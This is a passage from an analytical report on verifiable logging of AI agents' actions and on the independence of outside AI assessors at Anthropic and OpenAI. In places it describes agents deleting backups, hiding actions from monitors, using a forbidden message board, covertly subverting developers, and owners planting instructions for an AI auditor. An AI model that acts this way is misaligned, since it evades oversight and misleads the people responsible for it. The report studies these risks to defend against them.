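The ledger also revealed unintended omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects a reply if the model tries to use several tools at once. It then records neither the reply nor the rejection, and its records were missing such attempts in 19 of 28 runs. An assessor who relied on those records would undercount the agent's attempted actions, even though every entry was true.

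In another test, the harness reported a failed software test to the model as a pass, so the false result entered the ledger along with the model's other messages. The ledger's process records still showed the failure, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Calder's recorder should therefore capture both the agents' messages and what happens on the disk.

Dai and colleagues assumed that the operator was honest, because an operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it. In case that assumption fails, they suggest checking the ledger against the model supplier's own records. In one set of runs, the supplier had kept copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. Calder's assessor could use such copies if Calder rents its model from another company. When OpenAI or Anthropic runs its own model, the supplier and the operator are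 the same company, so the check loses its value in the cases where it would matter most. The experiments also covered only five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes, far shorter than the work in which serious incidents have occurred.

Web certificates suggest a way to prevent omissions as well as detect them. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Stradling (2021) says the intention is for browsers and other programs to eventually refuse any certificate that is not in a log, so that authorities will have to log them all. The hospital's storage system could likewise refuse any deletion request without a signed receipt from the log, so an agent could not delete a backup without leaving a record. This works when an agent has to act through somebody else's system, but not when it acts on Calder's own machines.

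### Attestation and the RATS roles

If Calder replaced the recorder with a version that skips embarrassing commands, or ran a different AI model from the one it described, the witness would receive valid roots of a misleading log. Hardware attestation can expose either change.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has published a general design for this in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334). The design separates three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the attester. In one of the document's examples, a healthcare system sends patient records to a machine only after confirming that the machine is in a good state. In Calder's case, the attester would be the machine that runs the recorder,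 the verifier an outside security firm, and the relying party the hospital. If Calder acted as its own verifier, the hospital would again have to rely on Calder's word.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) explains how the evidence is produced. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software it loads, and a security chip accumulates the hashes. On request, the chip signs the result together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old signed result. The verifier then compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

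Sokolov proposes combining this with a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and the outcome. He compares such a record to a logbook that an aircraft's crew write themselves. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Under his proposal, the chip's statement would include a hash of the action's outcome, so an operator could not attach a genuine statement to a different outcome.

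Sokolov tested the idea with four cases. The check accepted a correct setup, detected a swap of the value that stood for the AI model, and rejected both a reused old statement and a forged outcome. But he simulated the security chip in software, used a synthetic agent record, and ran no real model. He acknowledges that the test shows only that the steps work together, and doesn't show that they would be secure on real hardware.

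Attestation shows which code ran, but not whether that code works well. If the approved recorder misses deletions inside scripts, the attestation will still correctly show that the approved recorder was running. An attestation from one machine also does not cover agents that Calder runs on another. The hospital must trust the chip's manufacturer and the verifier, and an operator that keeps the hardware in its own building may be able to defeat its protection. Attestation makes it harder for Calder to falsify records from the start, but a second record held by another party is still better evidence.

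### Analysis that keeps both sides' secrets

An assessor often wants to test data that the operator has good reason not to hand over. Calder's transcripts contain patient files, and the assessor may have a list of planted events that must stay secret from Calder. A program can compare the two privately if it runs on protected hardware, an isolated part of a processor that shields its contents from the rest of the machine. Both sides approve the exact program and send it their encrypted data, and attestation lets each of them confirm that the approved program is running. The program could check the transcripts against the list and release only the number of planted events found, such as 54 of 60, so the assessor would see no patient files and Calder would not learn which events were planted.

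Some questions, such as whether an agent exceeded its instructions, are too loosely defined for a fixed program to answer. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts an AI auditor inside the protected hardware to answer them. The data owner first hashes every file, so it can't swap one later without detection. The outsider then asks questions, and the auditor may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most two bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. This is far too little to reconstruct a patient file, although one well-chosen question could still reveal whether a particular person is a patient.

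Rowstron tried the system on the software behind 21 published computer science papers, asking, for example, whether the code did what the paper described. The system could tell a paper's own code from code that belonged to a different paper. Checking whether agents behaved safely over three months would be much harder.

The design has weaknesses that matter for an operator's data. An owner could plant instructions in the files to influence the AI auditor. Rowstron accepts that the system can't prevent this and relies on a signed record of everything the auditor read, which would expose the planted instructions if anyone examined it later. But only the owner can decrypt the auditor's full reasoning, so if the auditor wrongly cleared Calder, the hospital would see only the word "true" and could not tell why. The prototype also sends questions and data to a commercial model outside the protected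 hardware, so the company that runs that model sees some of the secrets. A small open model inside the hardware avoids this but reasons less well.

The owner also decides which files go into the analysis. An assessor can limit this control by requiring the data to match the roots that the outside witness holds, so that Calder cannot prepare a cleaner set. But anything that never reached the log will still be missing from the analysis.

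### Declared scope

An unaltered record can still mislead readers about how much it covers, as with the web pages that one company's instrument cut off at about eight megabytes. Ghanem and Al-Bander relay another case from that company, in which the hashes of 298 pages changed between visits but 294 of those pages kept exactly the same length. A check that compared only lengths would have missed those 294 changes.

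Calder could make the same mistake by counting the files in the hospital's backup folder each night. If an agent overwrites a backup with an empty file of the same name, the count doesn't change. The record "412 files present" is accurate, but a reader may think it means 412 backups are intact.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want scope declarations that cover completion, population and exclusions. These would have exposed the reading limit but might not have exposed the length check, which could finish normally and cover every page. A useful declaration should therefore also state what the instrument compared. For the backups, it might read, "Counted file names in all 40 customer folders at 02:00; did not open any file." The hospital would then know to ask for a test that restores a backup.

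The operator writes the declaration, so the assessor has to test it like any other claim. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that a third party work out the exclusions again from the stated population. If Calder lists 40 customers but has 43 contracts, it should explain the other three contracts.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Inspectors of nuclear plants have long relied on equipment they do not fully control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, installs some of its own instruments. Others belong to the plant or serve both the plant and the inspectors, since a second set can be expensive or hard to fit. Before relying on data from such instruments, inspectors authenticate the data by establishing that they come from the right sensor and that nobody has altered them on the way.

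Inspectors can put the instrument in a sealed housing that shows whether it has been opened, or take their own copy of the signal close to the sensor, before it reaches the plant's computers. Digital signatures protect the data in transit. Inspectors can also test the instrument with a radioactive source of known strength, or compare its readings with their own measurements.

Much of this applies to Calder. The assessor could copy the traffic between agents and databases before Calder's logging software handles it. A planted event serves the same purpose as a source of known strength. The nuclear example also shows that an operator can own the recorder if an outsider can verify what enters and leaves it.

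But inspectors can check for missing nuclear material in a way that AI assessors cannot check for missing records of an agent's actions. Nuclear material does not vanish, so inspectors can compare what entered a plant with what left and what remains, and any shortfall needs an explanation. For AI assessors, the closest substitutes are outside counts such as the cloud provider's bill, which can reveal unrecorded activity but not whether it was harmful.

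### Costs, privacy and readiness

Hashing records takes little time or memory. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), a study of logs for small connected devices, reports processing more than 130,000 records a second and using less than five megabytes of memory for 100,000 records. At that speed, a quarter's log of about a million records would take about eight seconds to process. *Agent Flight Recorder* sets a target of less than a millisecond of delay per event.

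A full second record takes more resources to keep. The ledger in Dai and colleagues' later runs needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, and took up 2.78 times as much in practice because some harnesses rewrote their whole file at each step. The software was simple, at about 230 lines plus 15 to 26 for each record format. Operating the recorder is probably the larger burden, since somebody outside Calder has to maintain it and respond when it breaks. The parties also have to decide whether the agents keep working during a breakdown. If they do, Calder can create a gap in the record by causing one. If they stop, a fault in the recorder becomes an outage for every customer.

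Durable records also increase the privacy risk to the hospital's patients. Ghanem and Al-Bander would limit tamper-evident storage to the records on which the verdict depends. This reduces the amount of data stored, but somebody has to decide in advance which records to include, and if Calder decides, it can leave out the ones that reflect badly on it. It seems safer to hash every record and limit how long anyone keeps the contents.

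*Mandato* can store a hash in place of a sensitive value, and the operator can later reveal the value and prove that it matches. If the value is easy to guess, such as a date of birth, the recorder should add a long random number before hashing so that an outsider cannot find it by trying every date. If the hospital asks for deletion, Calder erases the contents and the random number. The hash stays in the tree so that the proofs for other records remain valid, but it reveals nothing about the erased contents. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents and lets the operator disclose single events, so an assessor who samples 300 records need not see the rest.

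Few agent systems had any of this by September 2026. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that only allows additions, but each framework wrote its own log. The researchers used an AI model to judge the code, and a second model from another vendor also found no framework that passed.

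Standards were not much further along. Zhao describes an IETF draft on managing AI agents' identities, which requires tamper-evident audit records. The required fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient, so a log could comply without showing where a confidential file went. An international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

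The table shows which changes each mechanism can expose. "Before recording" covers both false entries and events that the operator keeps out of the log.

| Mechanism | Changes by the AI | Changes by the operator afterwards | Changes by the operator before recording | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder that the agents cannot write to | Prevents changes to stored records | No | No | Ordinary engineering |
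| Signature with a key that the operator holds | Yes, if the AI cannot use the key | No | No | Ordinary engineering |
| Hash tree with roots at an outside witness | Yes, once the witness has the root | Yes, once the witness has the root | No | Proven for web certificates, rare for agents |
| Second record outside the operator's control | Yes, for actions it covers | Yes, for actions it covers | Yes, for actions it covers | Tested on short coding tasks |
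| Attestation of the recorder and model | Yes, if the AI replaced the approved software | No, unless combined with a witnessed log | Exposes replaced software, but not missing events | Hardware exists; Sokolov tested the link to agent records only on an imitation chip |
| Agreed analysis in protected hardware | No | Yes, if the data must match witnessed roots | No | Prototypes |

### Choosing a design

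Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest ordinary provider logs for low-risk systems, signed and witnessed logs for high-risk ones, and attested records where safety is critical. They call these levels provisional because nobody has yet measured how many faults each would catch. The order makes sense as protection against tampering, but most of the omissions described above would go undetected at all three levels. A second record kept by an outside party should therefore usually come before attestation.

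When the stakes are low, as with agents that draft newsletters, it is enough to keep the logs on a server the agents can't write to and email customers the log's root hash once a day. This costs very little and stops Calder from quietly rewriting old records after a complaint.

Stakes are medium when, for example, an agent edits customer databases and the customers have good backups of their own. In such cases, Calder should sign and number each record, send roots to at least two witnesses every minute, and declare the scope of each summary it publishes. Once a quarter, the assessor should compare the log with the customers' own storage logs. Those logs already exist, so using them as a second record adds little work beyond matching the entries.

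The hospital's only backup needs the strongest design. Its storage system should reject any deletion that lacks a receipt from the log, and the agents should stop if the recorder fails. A party outside Calder should run the recorder and keep a copy of what it collects. If the contents can't be shared because they include patient files, the assessor can run an agreed analysis in protected hardware.

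An AI company that runs its own models on its own machines is the hardest case, because it has no model supplier and often no customer who could keep a second record. An outside party would have to install a recorder on the company's premises and use attestation to check remotely that the recorder's software stays in place. Attestation is worth the effort here because the company could otherwise replace the recorder once the outsider left.

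## Who appoints, pays and admits the assessor, and who may publish

Suppose Calder installs the recorder, sends its roots to an outside witness and locks the data before the assessor arrives in January. But Calder also chose the assessor, pays the fee, decides which engineers the assessor may interview and can edit the report. The hospital could receive a report with no mention of its backup, even though the underlying records are excellent.

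In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both negotiated terms like these with outside assessors, and enough of them became public to compare.

### The September pledges and the agreements that followed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, he said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

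In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said the company had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

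Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and so far only METR has it.

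OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes many of the terms.

| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | Team and length | Terms for publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | METR needs no approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
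| Anthropic and Faculty | Model capabilities, resistance to attacks, and whether models behave as intended | Unsettled when Anthropic announced it | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluator firms |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
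| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | OpenAI's stated practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
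| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for good results.)

Critics immediately said that OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

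Both may be right, since access can be deep for one question and absent for the next. But most people wouldn't call such uneven access "employee-like". Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer. It excludes customer data and privileged legal advice, but this is less of a concern because many of Anthropic's own employees presumably can't see them either. Anthropic's terms for its other evaluators do not meet Amodei's standard, because first-tier evaluators still need approval to publish.

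### Appointment

Both companies chose their own assessors. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.

An operator that can freely choose its assessor can look for a lenient one. Suppose Calder has had a serious problem, five firms want the job, and each has an independent 30% chance of being willing to call the problem minor. If the hospital picked a firm at random, the chance of getting a willing one would be 30%. If Calder can sound out all five before it signs, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. This can happen even if no firm is corrupt, because honest firms can disagree about what counts as serious.

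The remedy is to have someone else choose the assessor, such as a regulator or a group of customers, or to draw one at random from a list of qualified firms, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. Random selection works less well when few firms are qualified. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, for example because a model pretends to share its developer's aims during training. A random draw from a long list could produce a team that misses such problems. The operator also has a fair interest in keeping out anyone who might steal its secrets. It can do this without choosing the firm if it has the right to reject a named person for a stated security reason.

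So far, the companies do not seem to have used their freedom to find lenient assessors. METR criticized the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic later gave METR more access than any other evaluator. Even thezvi, who thinks OpenAI's terms break Altman's promise, calls OpenAI's four choices of assessor good. But a company that chooses well this year is still free to pick a milder assessor next year, and might want to after a damaging report.

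### Payment and other business

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It does accept access and tokens from the companies it assesses, and METR's *Featured Research* says it uses them for "evaluations, research, and engineering". The tokens it uses for general research and engineering create a greater conflict of interest than those it uses for an assessment, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less of that work.

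Donations may not grow as fast as the work, and donors' opinions about AI can affect whom they fund. Operators could instead pay a fixed fee into a fund that somebody else controls, and the fund would hire the assessor. The operator would still pay for the assessment, but it couldn't reward a favourable verdict with the next contract. However, somebody would have to run the fund, and the operator could no longer bargain over price or refuse to pay for poor work.

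A modest fee may matter less than the assessor's other business with the operator. Accenture, Faculty's parent company, sells services that help companies adopt Anthropic's models. On its page about the partnership, Accenture offers "a ready-made bench of Claude experts" and promises faster deployment with less risk. It has also launched a cybersecurity product with Anthropic. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for some common use, Accenture could lose sales.

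Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a very large firm and could no doubt survive without Anthropic, so Faculty might pass this test. But a firm can have a lot to lose without being dependent. A better test would be how much the assessor and its parent earn from selling or installing the operator's products, with the figure made public. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, and publishing this figure would help people decide whether to trust them.

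A strict rule that an assessor may do no other business with the operator would exclude most large consulting firms, which are among the few organisations that could quickly supply hundreds of trained staff. That would be a real loss for an AI company with many systems to check. An operator could reasonably use such a firm for routine checks and reserve the questions that could stop a product launch for an assessor that sells it nothing else.

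Goodfire's position at OpenAI raises a different problem. Its researchers will help to monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience. This may be the most useful of the four projects for making models safer, but an assessor that helped to repair a model is poorly placed to judge the repair. For much the same reason, a firm that audits a listed company in the United States may not also keep its books. thezvi writes that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a good sign that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but an assessor should still have to disclose any talks about a purchase, because the possibility of such a large sale could influence anyone.

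### Scope

A narrow scope can keep a problem out of the report even if the assessor may publish everything it finds. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety capabilities and safeguards. If the operator writes those claims, it also decides most of what the assessor tests.

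Apollo Research's work follows this pattern. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert efforts to work against its developer:

- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it

Apollo Research can reject any of these claims, but the third depends heavily on OpenAI's own monitoring. For the first stage, OpenAI lists "monitoring systems and flagged behaviors" among the things it will provide. To learn what the monitors missed, Apollo Research would also need a random sample of unflagged sessions.

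METR has better terms on this point, but its work covers only one training run. Within that run, it sets its own priorities, designs its own searches and experiments, and can sample the model's recorded attempts at tasks. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

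As thezvi points out, none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This looks like the most serious gap. In June 2026, an alarm led OpenAI's responders to agents that were using a forbidden message board, and on-call staff advised against stopping the run. An assessor who studied only the model would not learn about that decision. Anthropic's agreement with METR, by contrast, covers incidents and practices.

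A narrow scope has advantages. A team of six can be more useful answering one question properly than skimming a whole company. OpenAI has argued that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, which also prevents either side from quietly dropping a question once the answer starts to look awkward. Letting the assessor pursue any lead takes more of the operator's staff time, exposes more secrets and makes the length of the work unpredictable. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the main questions and reserve some of the time, perhaps a fifth, for unexpected leads.

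### Access and the companies' case for limiting it

Before the embedded programmes began, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of its internal monitoring, from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI's staff accompanied both researchers on site, and that they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They still found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. A closely supervised assessment can therefore still be useful, at least when the assessors are looking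 for flaws in software.

The companies' worries about sharing information with assessors are serious. Anthropic says some of the information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An assessor who learns how one company trains its models could take the method to a rival without copying any files. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having employees observe the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

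The second measure seems fair if it applies to individuals. Applying it to whole organisations would be harmful, since METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI and few others can do the same work. Permanent observation does more harm. An engineer is unlikely to mention a suppressed alarm while a colleague from the legal department takes notes, and the company would learn which files interested the assessor. Software that records what assessors copy would protect secrets with less interference, especially if the company may look at those records only after a suspected leak.

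For its proposed tests on unreleased models, METR asked in October for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Such access lets an assessor repeat an experiment with one detail changed, while an assessor given only results can judge only whether the company's account of them is consistent.

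Some security specialists doubt that even full access would be enough. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, but Krell notes that bank examiners work in whole teams and follow a process established over decades.

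Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but they may not need to. Over four months they have 24 person-months, and reading a random sample of 3,000 transcripts would take about three person-months. That sample would be enough to set a useful upper limit on the rate of common failures. They would learn little from it about the quality of hundreds of management decisions, so they would need to say which questions they had not examined.

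### What employees may tell an assessor

Employees can tell an assessor about events that left no record, but the operator can restrict this by deciding whom the assessor may meet. OpenAI has a list of staff approved to speak with Apollo Research. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

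Suppose five of Calder's 200 engineers know that logging was off for a weekend, and the assessor is allowed to interview only 20. Even if Calder picked the 20 at random, there would be about a 59% chance that none of the five was among them. Calder would probably choose experienced people who explain things well, and they may not have been on duty that weekend.

Apollo Research also agreed not to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

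The rule sensibly guards against faulty memories and rumours, though an assessor should look for a second source anyway. But it also makes the company the judge of whether its own employee was right. To request the attestation, the assessor has to tell the company what it heard, and in a small team that may reveal who said it. The right to report a refusal keeps the rule from being a simple veto, but only if the assessor can describe the subject, because a reader learns almost nothing from "OpenAI declined to confirm one statement".

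Anthropic's approach is looser. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Contact with staff also gave METR evidence for a separate study, published in November, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used interviews and informal Slack polls. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the estimate is unreliable, but METR could publish it with its source and let readers discount it.

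### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

The researchers say the stated reasons were a pretext. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He said he got no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real cause was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property,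 and he denies doing so. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement on X, quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it agreed with the recommendations in their letter. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also claimed that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI also referred to a breach of trust that the researchers' statements had not mentioned.

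Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they have not seen any. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have legal reasons to keep the details private. But the effect on other employees is much the same whoever is right, because anyone at OpenAI who considers answering an assessor's question knows that the company's contact for METR lost his job and that, by his account, nobody told him which remark was wrong.

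A written rule would help both sides by listing what employees may tell an assessor without asking first and promising that the company will not punish them for sharing it. If the company later dismisses someone who worked with an assessor, an outside lawyer could review the evidence in private and publish only whether it supports the stated reason. The review would delay a dismissal that might be urgent, but the company could suspend the employee's access to secrets in the meantime.

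### Control of the text

METR published its 2026 work on very different terms. In June, OpenAI required that its communications and legal team review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR disclosed at the top of the post. For the pilot review that summer, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they said they expected greater transparency in future. For the November study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has the best terms of the four, because the company can redact only in narrow categories and METR can argue in public that a redaction was wrong.

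Those terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, despite the September pledges, and that Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators who had worked with it before have control over their methods, conclusions and publications. It said it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

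Letting the company comment on an assessor's report is harmless and often useful, since assessors make mistakes. The company has much more power if it must also approve the report, because it can delay the report until it no longer matters or trade its approval for milder wording. Readers of an approved report cannot tell whether either happened.

Redactions are harder to judge, because information that reveals a trade secret may also be evidence of a risk. In the November study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would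 help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

The argument is good for details of method but weaker for the company's own estimate of how much AI is speeding up its research, which would give a rival little help in copying it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR used figures in the private version to calculate 1.97 for one of the main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was true, but a reader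 could easily have pictured a much lower number. Only an outsider who had seen both versions and was free to comment could correct that impression.

An operator may also allow publication because it serves the operator's interests. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that same month. The finding alarmed people who worry about safety, but some investors may well have liked it. Anthropic's permission to publish it is therefore weaker evidence of openness than permission to publish a finding that could only have hurt the company.

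Both sides could accept a neutral referee for disputed redactions, who would be allowed to see the full text and would decide whether a passage falls into an agreed category. The operator would have to trust one more person with its secrets, and each dispute would take time, but the referee would have no stake in the report's conclusion.

### Ending the arrangement

An assessor who can publish freely may still hold back if the operator can end the relationship. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced how it wrote up its investigation of OpenAI.

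Short agreements increase this pressure. Transluce has six weeks and hopes for a longer second assessment in early 2027, with access to more models. METR's second project at OpenAI still needs an agreed scope. Both may have to negotiate with OpenAI while they decide how bluntly to describe what they found. A term of two or three years, which the operator can end only for a stated reason, would separate negotiation from reporting. The operator would then risk having to keep an assessor who turns out to be careless or slow, but a short trial period would reduce that risk. The operator also needs the right to suspend access the same day if there is a security breach.

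The assessor also needs the right to announce that it reached no verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in February 2026 Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An assessor that may publish only a verdict will sometimes publish nothing, and the public will not know that anyone examined the system. Granting this right does the operator very little harm, unless it had hoped to cite the assessor's name.

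In September, evaluators published an open letter setting out their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Protection from retaliation would have to cover non-renewal as well as dismissal to be worth much, since a company can usually remove an assessor by letting the contract expire.

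### What the White House accord and existing laws require

A rule can require an independent verdict and still leave the operator to collect all the evidence. Most of the existing rules do so.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in late September 2026, includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and according to Reuters it does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore comply by hiring an assessor who reads only what the company supplies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. The agreements probably do meet those commitments, which are much weaker than what Altman had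 promised.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. The provider and the organisation that uses the system must each keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. When they do, they will improve the records, but the operator will still hold them. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, the provider also checks its own system against the rules. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need outside certification.

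The Act goes further for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. They come closest to independent data collection, because the Commission can run its own tests and record the results. But the Commission would still depend on the company's records to find out what an agent had already done inside the company.

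Under a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, developers of the riskiest models should bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. The developer still appoints the evaluators, so the code adds a second judgement without adding a second set of records.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated software to screen candidates to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the software, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. These rules are strict, but the audit normally relies on the employer's or vendor's own data about past candidates. An auditor with no conflict of interest could therefore calculate every figure correctly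 without learning that a group of applicants was missing from the data.

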